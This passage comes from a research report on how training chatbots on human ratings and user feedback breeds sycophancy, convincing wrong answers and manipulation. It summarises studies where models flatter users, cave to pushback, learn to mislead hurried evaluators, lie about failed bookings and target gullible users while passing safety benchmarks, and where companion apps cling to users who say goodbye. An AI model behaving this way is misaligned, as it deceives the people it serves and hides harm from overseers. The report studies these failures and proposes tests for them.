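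After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction, because HH had done better on daily return visits. Of the live measures in the table, only the share of edits kept depends directly on whether users still want the work after they have had a chance to test it.

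## When highly rated answers are less accurate

Users noticed the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days. A fluent wrong answer about medicine or tax is harder to catch, because people usually ask such questions when they don't know the answer. Ratings can make such answers more common in four steps:

1. Raters can't check every claim in an answer, so they miss some errors.
2. They judge partly by cues they can see, such as agreement with the user, confidence and polish.
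3. The reward model learns to score those cues highly.
4. Optimisation against the reward model makes the cues more common, including in wrong answers.

Researchers have tested all four steps, but mostly one at a time and with different models. There is good evidence that raters miss errors and that some answers win comparisons because they agree with the user. Whether training then makes a model less accurate depends on the reward model, the prompts and what the raters could check.

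### Agreement in human comparisons

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots trained with human feedback, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The chatbots gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even when a user only tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

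The researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset to find out whether human judgements could be the cause. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so in these data agreement alone could usually decide only close comparisons.

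To test agreement directly against truth, the researchers then collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a language model wrote a persuasive paragraph defending the misconception and another explaining why it was wrong. To make the defence as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

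The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the defence above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", for 95% of the misconceptions. This figure is weaker evidence about how the model treats truth than it seems, because a full paragraph has an obvious advantage over a single short sentence. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the defence, but for the hardest misconceptions the defence still scored higher 45% of the time.

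Crowd workers chose 1,330 times between a response defending a misconception and one correcting it with an explanation, without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's stated belief, so they had less reason than a real user to favour agreement. However, the hardest group includes debatable claims, such as that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the claims they labelled misconceptions may be true.

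Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects, which differed by type of sycophancy and by method.

| Type of sycophancy | Best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model | Reinforcement learning of Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning of an earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praising text the user likes | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Giving the answer the user suggests | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Repeating the user's mistake | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

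Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed. The researchers also tried giving the reward model a request for truthful answers before it scored responses. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than with the ordinary one. Selecting answers with the ordinary reward model therefore sacrificed some accuracy, even where it reduced sycophancy overall.

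### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases agreement and when it reduces it. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the error. Let p be the reference model's probability of agreeing. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales, so the new odds of agreement are

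p/(1 − p) × M₁/M₀.

Here M₁ is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0.5, and β is 0.25. The ratio M₁/M₀ is then e², or 7.4. If the reference model agreed 20% of the time, the best policy agrees 65% of the time. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, the best policy agrees 7% of the time. A model that reliably corrects a false belief before training is therefore much harder to train to agree with it.

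A reward model can score corrections higher on average and still increase agreement when used for training. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 1.5. Agreeing answers then average only 0.15. At β = 1, training reduces agreement from 20% to 17%. At β = 0.25, where training is stronger, the exponential weights the charming answers so heavily that agreement rises to 58%. So even if a mild training run reduces sycophancy, a stronger one may not.

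To see how often real reward models favour agreement with the user, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

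That last result almost follows from the method itself, since best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring answer. But it could explain the mixed results in the table above. A single reward model can score agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others, so the overall effect depends on which prompts a developer uses.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues expect the second cause to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. They have not tested this conjecture, but it matters for live products, where thumbs, hearts and continued chats all come from that person. In Claude's conversation logs, users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, which fits the conjecture.

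### A reward model that reduced sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a counterexample. They asked a chatbot to comment on each poem in a set three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after "I really like the poem" and once after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged whether each of the last two comments was more positive than the first. The "positivity gap" is the difference between how often this was true when the user liked the poem and how often it was true when the user disliked it. The gap would be near zero for a chatbot that ignored the user's opinion.

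They then used best-of-N, with up to 32 comments per poem, to optimise against two reward models. As N grew, the gap widened with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of human and AI judgements, but narrowed with Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on AI judgements.

Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided the bias of human raters because it was trained on AI judgements, or may have been too small to learn that bias. The two reward models differ in both training data and size, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show that AI judgements reliably prevent sycophancy, because the model that supplied them was itself prone to it. Starling-LM, a chatbot trained against Starling-RM with reinforcement learning, was slightly more sycophantic than the chatbot it started from, although that test used only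 100 poems.

Developers therefore have to test whether their reward model favours sycophancy. They can't assume it does just because it learned from ratings, or rule it out because the ratings came from an AI.

### Convincing without being correct

Cues other than agreement can also mislead raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing to people trying to judge correctness. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the loop described in the first section.

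In the reading task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against either a general reward model, trained on people's votes between chatbots, or a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. In the programming task, another small model wrote solutions to coding problems. Its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

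The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 computing students for the programming task. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer was generated before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
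|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers barely became more accurate. On the reading task, the judges' 58.5% error rate was worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

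The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so lack of effort alone doesn't explain their mistakes. The code was harder to read, so they relied on their own tests, and the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of them. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics.

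### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the set-up (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

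They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, the full passages, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the sign of reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passages.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study in their replication, so they don't know whether people would approve more of the new model's remaining wrong answers. They also did not rerun the other reading set-up or the programming task, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short too. They accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether this experiment shows how large the effect is in normal training.

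The judges in the original study did make more mistakes after the models were trained, but the replication undermines the claim that ordinary training caused this. A fairer reading is that a model learns to persuade when neither it nor the reward model has the information needed to be right. Wen and colleagues' own control supports this reading. When they rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

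Ratings can therefore improve accuracy when the facts are available. The general reward model in the corrected experiment was trained on people's preferences, and training against it raised accuracy by 23 points. A developer can give annotators and the reward model the source documents that an answer relies on. Live users often have no source to check, and Meta's heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

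### What a warm style can cost

People also tend to like a friendly tone, and it may affect accuracy even when nobody rates the answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026; first circulated in 2025). They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people, making the style warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, ranging from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

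The study shows that training a model on warm text, a style raters may favour, can make it less accurate. The training used no ratings, so the study does not show that ratings themselves reduce accuracy.

The researchers compared the models before and after on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increase was larger when the user expressed sadness or a false belief.

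| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 7 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| An emotion and a false belief | 12.1 points |

The study's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but these are well above the average for plain questions. A developer who ran only standard tests of general knowledge and maths would have missed the problem, because scores barely fell, except for the smallest model's on general knowledge.

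Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training data, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models were at least about as accurate as the originals. This is the best evidence that warmth itself contributed to the loss of accuracy, although the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways.

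Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that conclusion. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% with either version. On trivia, it fell from 66% to 64% with the original replies and to 60% with the warm ones. Much of the loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from training on old chat logs that are very different from the test questions.

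Shi and colleagues found that training on warm replies did little harm to maths or factual accuracy when the training examples resembled the tests. But training on warm replies lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of whether a model under pressure sticks to the answers it gives to neutral questions. When the replies to the same prompts were warm only for emotional support and firmer or more neutral elsewhere, the scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points.

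The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The cold-style control used larger models and far fewer conversations, which probably limited the general damage from fine-tuning and made the effect of warmth easier to see. Both studies suggest that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. A developer who wants a friendly chatbot should include training examples in which it disagrees kindly, and should vary its tone with the task.

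### Sycophancy in current models

The best current models resist direct pushback on questions with a definite answer. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested this with problems in statics, the branch of engineering that deals with forces in structures at rest. Each model received a student's correct work and a message from the student insisting that the work was wrong.

| Model | Correct work confirmed despite the pushback |
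|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.5% |

Some of these failures may reflect weak engineering knowledge. But even on problems they had solved themselves, the commercial models rejected the student's correct solution 12.4% of the time overall. The rate was 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

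*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models abandoned correct judgements in 13% to 27.5% of trials when users asserted something false. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did so in 18%.

Older tests may no longer distinguish between models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports sycophancy rates at or near zero for three recent small and mid-sized models on questions like those Sharma and colleagues introduced. It also includes a test of social sycophancy, which covers excessive reassurance and unquestioning acceptance of the user's account of a situation. On ten open-ended requests for advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning validated the user's feelings 80% of the time, compared with 30% for people. Ten prompts are far too few for a reliable rate, but the results suggest that a model can pass the factual tests and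 still be too agreeable when giving advice.

Progress has also been uneven over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) used AI judges to score how severe sycophancy was in several generations of Gemini. The average score was 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.42 for a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro, although the later model was far better at reasoning. The large gains on the statics problems came after that preview and concern a narrower behaviour. Greater ability does not seem to reduce sycophancy by itself, so each new version needs its own test.

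### Testing for lost accuracy

A developer can start by testing the reward model before training the generator. For a few hundred prompts that contain a false belief, the developer can write several answers that agree with the belief and several that correct it, matched for length and polish, and then count the prompts on which the agreeing answers score higher on average. Without matching, the test partly measures whether longer answers score higher, as the one with the bare corrections did. The highest-scoring agreeing answers are worth checking separately, since strong optimisation will favour them.

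The simplest test of the chatbot itself is to swap the user's stated opinion and keep everything else the same. For a poem or a business plan, the positivity gap measures the effect. Starling-LM's comments were more positive than its neutral comment for 70% of the poems the user liked and 7% of those the user disliked, a gap of 63 points. The developer can also ask a factual question with no opinion, with the right answer suggested and with a wrong answer suggested, then compare accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends scoring agreement and correctness separately, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault.

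If an AI model judges the replies, the developer should show it each pair in both orders. When Papadatos and Freedman reversed the order of two comments, GPT-4's choice of the more positive one changed in 17.5% of cases, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

Another test is to push back on answers the chatbot has already given. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive changes (right to wrong) from progressive ones (wrong to right). A single accuracy figure can hide both. Suppose a chatbot answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. When the user objects to every answer, the chatbot abandons 120 correct answers and fixes 100 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, even though the chatbot abandoned 15% of its correct answers.

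Some of those changes would have happened without any pressure. The study of AI agents found that a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) controls for this by replaying each conversation with only the user's line changed. If the chatbot in the example abandons 40 correct answers after a neutral line, pressure accounts for the other 80 of the 120 changes, or 10% of its correct answers.

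Neither test would catch a model that has learned to give convincing wrong answers. To detect this, a developer has to compare quick ratings with checked accuracy, before and after training. Ordinary raters judge a random sample of answers at their normal pace, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. Experts then check the same answers against the source documents with no time limit. If approval rises by ten points and checked accuracy by one, the raters are responding mostly to something other than accuracy.

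The most useful figure from this comparison is the share of wrong answers that the quick raters approved. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, it should cover only questions that both versions got wrong. Otherwise, a better model could look more deceptive because its remaining mistakes are on harder questions. With 200 such shared mistakes and an approval rate of around 40%, an increase of less than about ten points could be chance. An accurate model makes few mistakes, so the developer may have to collect thousands of answers, or choose difficult questions, to find 200.

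## When highly rated answers harm the user

Checking an answer against source documents won't reveal harm if the answer contains no factual error. In one test scenario, a user asked a chatbot whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The chatbot replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. An expert would find no false statement in this reply, but it could make the user less willing to apologise.

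The scenario comes from a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They measured how often chatbots endorse bad behaviour and how this affects the people who ask for advice.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Stanford's account of the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), reports that the researchers compared 11 language models with human judgements. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes the test material: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature. The researchers chose only Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, ranging from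 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. They endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

Both accounts report that the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. This is almost certainly a gap in percentage points, because the average includes Reddit posts that the researchers chose because people disapproved of the poster. People's endorsement rate on those posts was close to zero, so a percentage increase from it would be meaningless. On the general requests, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher, or at least about twice as high.

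The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people read about a conflict, imagined they were the person at fault, and received either a sycophantic or a critical reply. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Measure | Sycophantic replies compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43–62% higher for written scenarios, 25% higher in live chats |
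| Willingness to apologise or repair the conflict | 10–28% lower |
| Apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person | 50% of participants, compared with 75% |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9–15% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | 6–8% higher |
| Trust in its moral integrity | 6–9% higher |
| Willingness to use it again | 13% higher |

Training on these participants' ratings would have favoured the replies that made them less willing to make amends. Asking them which chatbot was biased would not have helped, because they judged the two kinds equally objective. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence either.

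However, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the non-sycophantic model in the scenario experiments to criticise the user politely. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, and the study had no truly neutral condition to separate this effect from that of sycophancy.

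It is also unclear whether the live chats harmed anyone, because nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. Someone who had behaved well may have been right not to apologise. The written scenarios are better evidence, although Reddit's readers may share the norms of one demographic group. All the experiments measured attitudes and intentions after a brief interaction, and none checked whether people later reconciled.

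### What Claude users approved of

The Claude study by Sharma and colleagues provides evidence from ordinary use. The researchers used an automated classifier to check 1.5 million conversations for three risks: that the chatbot would distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

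In the separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some of the harm became visible only later. In about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached. They often regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." Users could regret a message even if nothing in it was false.

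These ratings do not show that users preferred the risky replies to safer ones, because users were not offered a choice between them. Each rating also covered a whole conversation rather than a single reply. A test of one of Anthropic's own reward models was less worrying: on 360 prompts designed to lead the chatbot to take over, best-of-N selection with this model barely changed the share of disempowering answers. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers may therefore not reproduce the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but this one did not correct the problem.

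### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on user feedback can create harmful behaviour, using language models to simulate the users. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3, an eight-billion-parameter chatbot, on the simulated users' feedback in four kinds of conversation. They used KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

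| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Good news, since users could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
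| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme opinions |

The original chatbot had received safety training and showed little of this behaviour, apart from some bad advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers found the same pattern with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

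In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk. The researchers therefore made most users in that setting reward sound advice. They called the rest "gameable" because harmful replies could win their approval. Each conversation began with a short description of the user, which portrayed gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

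Such a small group can have this effect because the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty applies to each prompt separately. If the prompt reveals what kind of person is asking, the ratings of the other 98% do not change the best answer for that person, although a small group does supply fewer training examples. The same mechanism lets a chatbot suit its tone to different users, and a memory feature could supply clues about what kind of person the user is.

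### Why average ratings hide the harm

Suppose that 70% of ordinary users approve of a chatbot's replies, and that approval among the 2% of users who are gameable rises from 30% to 90% once the chatbot starts encouraging them. Overall approval rises from 69.2% to 70.4%, which looks like a small improvement. Splitting the figures by type of user would not reveal the problem either, because the users at risk are the ones whose ratings improved.

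Reading random conversations may also miss the problem. If 2% of users are gameable and the chatbot encourages harm in 80% of its conversations with them, that is 1.6% of all conversations. Someone who reads 50 at random has a 45% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests also missed the problem in the experiment. With 2% gameable users, the trained chatbot's sycophancy and toxicity scores were the same as before training, because the test questions did not contain the clues that triggered the behaviour.

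Williams and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. A developer who searched it for openly malicious plans would have found few.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was adding examples from public safety datasets to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

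The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather, which is harder to recognise as manipulation. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones.

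### From simulated users to real ones

The simulation showed that a chatbot can learn through training to identify and exploit a small group of users. It could not show how large that group is in a real product, because the researchers chose which simulated users would reward harm and gave the chatbot clues to recognise them. They acknowledge that the setup for advice on risky actions was unrealistic, but argue that the result matters if even a few real users behave like the simulated ones. The Claude ratings make this plausible, since some users approved of conversations that put them at risk, but the ratings do not show that a chatbot has learned to single those users out.

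Real feedback is also much scarcer. If gameable users make up 2% of a product's users and rate 0.6% of turns, the same rate as the Google developers in the section on collecting ratings, a million turns would yield only 120 ratings from them. That may be too few for a small product to learn from, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would soon collect enough. Real users are also less consistent than simulated ones, which would slow the learning further.

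Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with people, because it would be expensive and could be unethical. They cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, but later researchers found flaws in its training setup that weaken that argument. The simulation is best treated as a warning about what to test for. Developers who train on live feedback should test with realistic user profiles, including those of isolated or dependent people.

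### Training to win an audience

Some developers optimise directly for an audience's choices, such as whether to buy an advertised product. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version the majority preferred. In a second method, shown in the table below, they also trained the model to predict the audience's written reasons. They used GPT-4o to check the results for harmful content.

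| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Type of harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
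| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Most of these problems are factual, such as a pitch for a watch case that advertised "soft and flexible silicone material" when the product description did not mention silicone. But training also made populist rhetoric more common in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour more common in the social media posts, and neither requires a false claim. The researchers compared the same models before and after training and had told them to stay truthful, so the training caused these changes, not the instructions.

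The percentages in the paper's abstract make the trade-off look more consistent than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures pair one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation and populism. Some of the increases also involve very few texts. Llama's encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose by 39.8%, from about 10 to about 14 of 1,024 posts. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from 17 posts to 49, is more convincing, but Llama's social media disinformation fell.

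El and Zou tested only one result with people. In 925 comparisons of sales pitches, participants chose the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. This confirms that the pitches appealed to real people, but it doesn't show that they misled anyone into buying something. The experiment supports the limited conclusion that training for an audience's approval can increase harmful content, though the amount depends heavily on the model and the task.

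### When the user says goodbye

AI companion apps, which offer characters to befriend or date, often earn more when people chat for longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps and end each one by saying goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for attempts to keep the user from leaving.

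The study found attempts to keep departing users in the conversation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five apps was 37%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

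The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
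|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but people who received a neutral goodbye wrote so little that even a few messages produced a large multiple. The hint kept people less than 90 seconds longer. Their reasons for staying are more troubling than the lost time. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra activity. Of the users in 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying out of politeness.

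A company that looked only at messages sent would count this as success. Asking users about the app would reveal the problem with the pleading and the grabbed arm, which made people want to quit, but not with the hint, which kept people longest without raising their intention to quit. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, so its effect did not depend on a long relationship.

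The audit can't show what caused these replies. A company may have instructed its characters to cling to users, or trained them on signals that reward longer chats. On several of the apps, users write the characters, so a possessive character may be following its description. A model could also have learned dramatic farewells from fiction. Chai is the only one of these apps that this report has already described as trained for longer conversations, and it had the lowest rate of these replies among the five commercial apps. That is evidence against a simple link between such training and clinging, although Chai's system may have changed since 2023.

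To tell whether an effect comes from training or from a product choice such as the character descriptions, a company could send its model the same goodbye messages before and after training on engagement, keeping the descriptions unchanged. It could then remove the descriptions and repeat the test. Outsiders usually can't do this because they can only use the finished app.

### Warmth, loneliness and wellbeing

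Defenders of warm chatbots argue that people value the support and benefit from it, and there is some evidence for this. De Freitas and colleagues cite their group's earlier research, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In one dataset from that research, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A week is long enough to detect relief, but too short to show whether people later see more or less of their friends.

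Results for wellbeing more broadly are less encouraging. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but their wellbeing did not improve. This is consistent with the loneliness result, because a conversation can make someone feel less alone that evening even if the advice doesn't help with their problem. Neither result justifies treating a thumbs-up as a measure of lasting benefit.

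There is less direct evidence on dependence. In Claude conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on the chatbot, Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of users had little or no other support, because it was absent or rejected. Most had some support, with gaps that the chatbot filled. These are single conversations, so they can't show whether the isolation led to the chatbot use or resulted from it. Taking a companion away can also hurt users. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described reactions that resembled grief.

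The *Science* study suggests that developers can make chatbots both kind and honest. The study varied the tone of the replies from warm and human to neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were at fault or wanted to repair the conflict, but endorsement of their conduct did. The sycophantic replies also barely mentioned the other person's point of view. A chatbot could therefore comfort a user after an argument and still ask how the argument looked to the other person. Whether users would rate such a reply as highly as plain agreement is a separate question, which a developer could test by varying warmth and endorsement independently.

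### How users notice flattery

Some users recognise flattery and try to stop it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People there spotted stock praise such as "Beautiful" and "Perfect". Some tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately bad business ideas to see whether it would object, or by pretending to be a different person. Others asked the same question in a different tone or compared its answer with another chatbot's.

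Users' most common remedy was to write custom instructions, which came up in about 8% of the discussions. One user told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, and another learned to ask questions without hinting at the desired answer. Some skipped the compliments, while others switched to a different chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One person lost confidence in their own judgement and gave up a project after realising that ChatGPT had been flattering them about it.

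Other users defended the behaviour. They said validation had helped them with trauma, self-criticism and autistic meltdowns, or had helped them recognise abuse. A few credited it with saving their lives. Noshin and colleagues estimate that positive feelings appeared in about 10% of the discussions and serious concerns in about 9%. These estimates come from matching lists of words, so the small difference means little. The positive category also included reactions to related behaviour, such as friendliness, as well as to false praise.

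Forum posts can't be used to estimate how many users notice flattery, because people who never suspect it have no reason to post about it. Better evidence comes from the *Science* study, whose participants found flattering and critical chatbots equally objective. Developers should therefore not rely on complaints or custom instructions to protect users, since the people who write an instruction asking for criticism already know they need it.

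### Individual cases and commercial incentives

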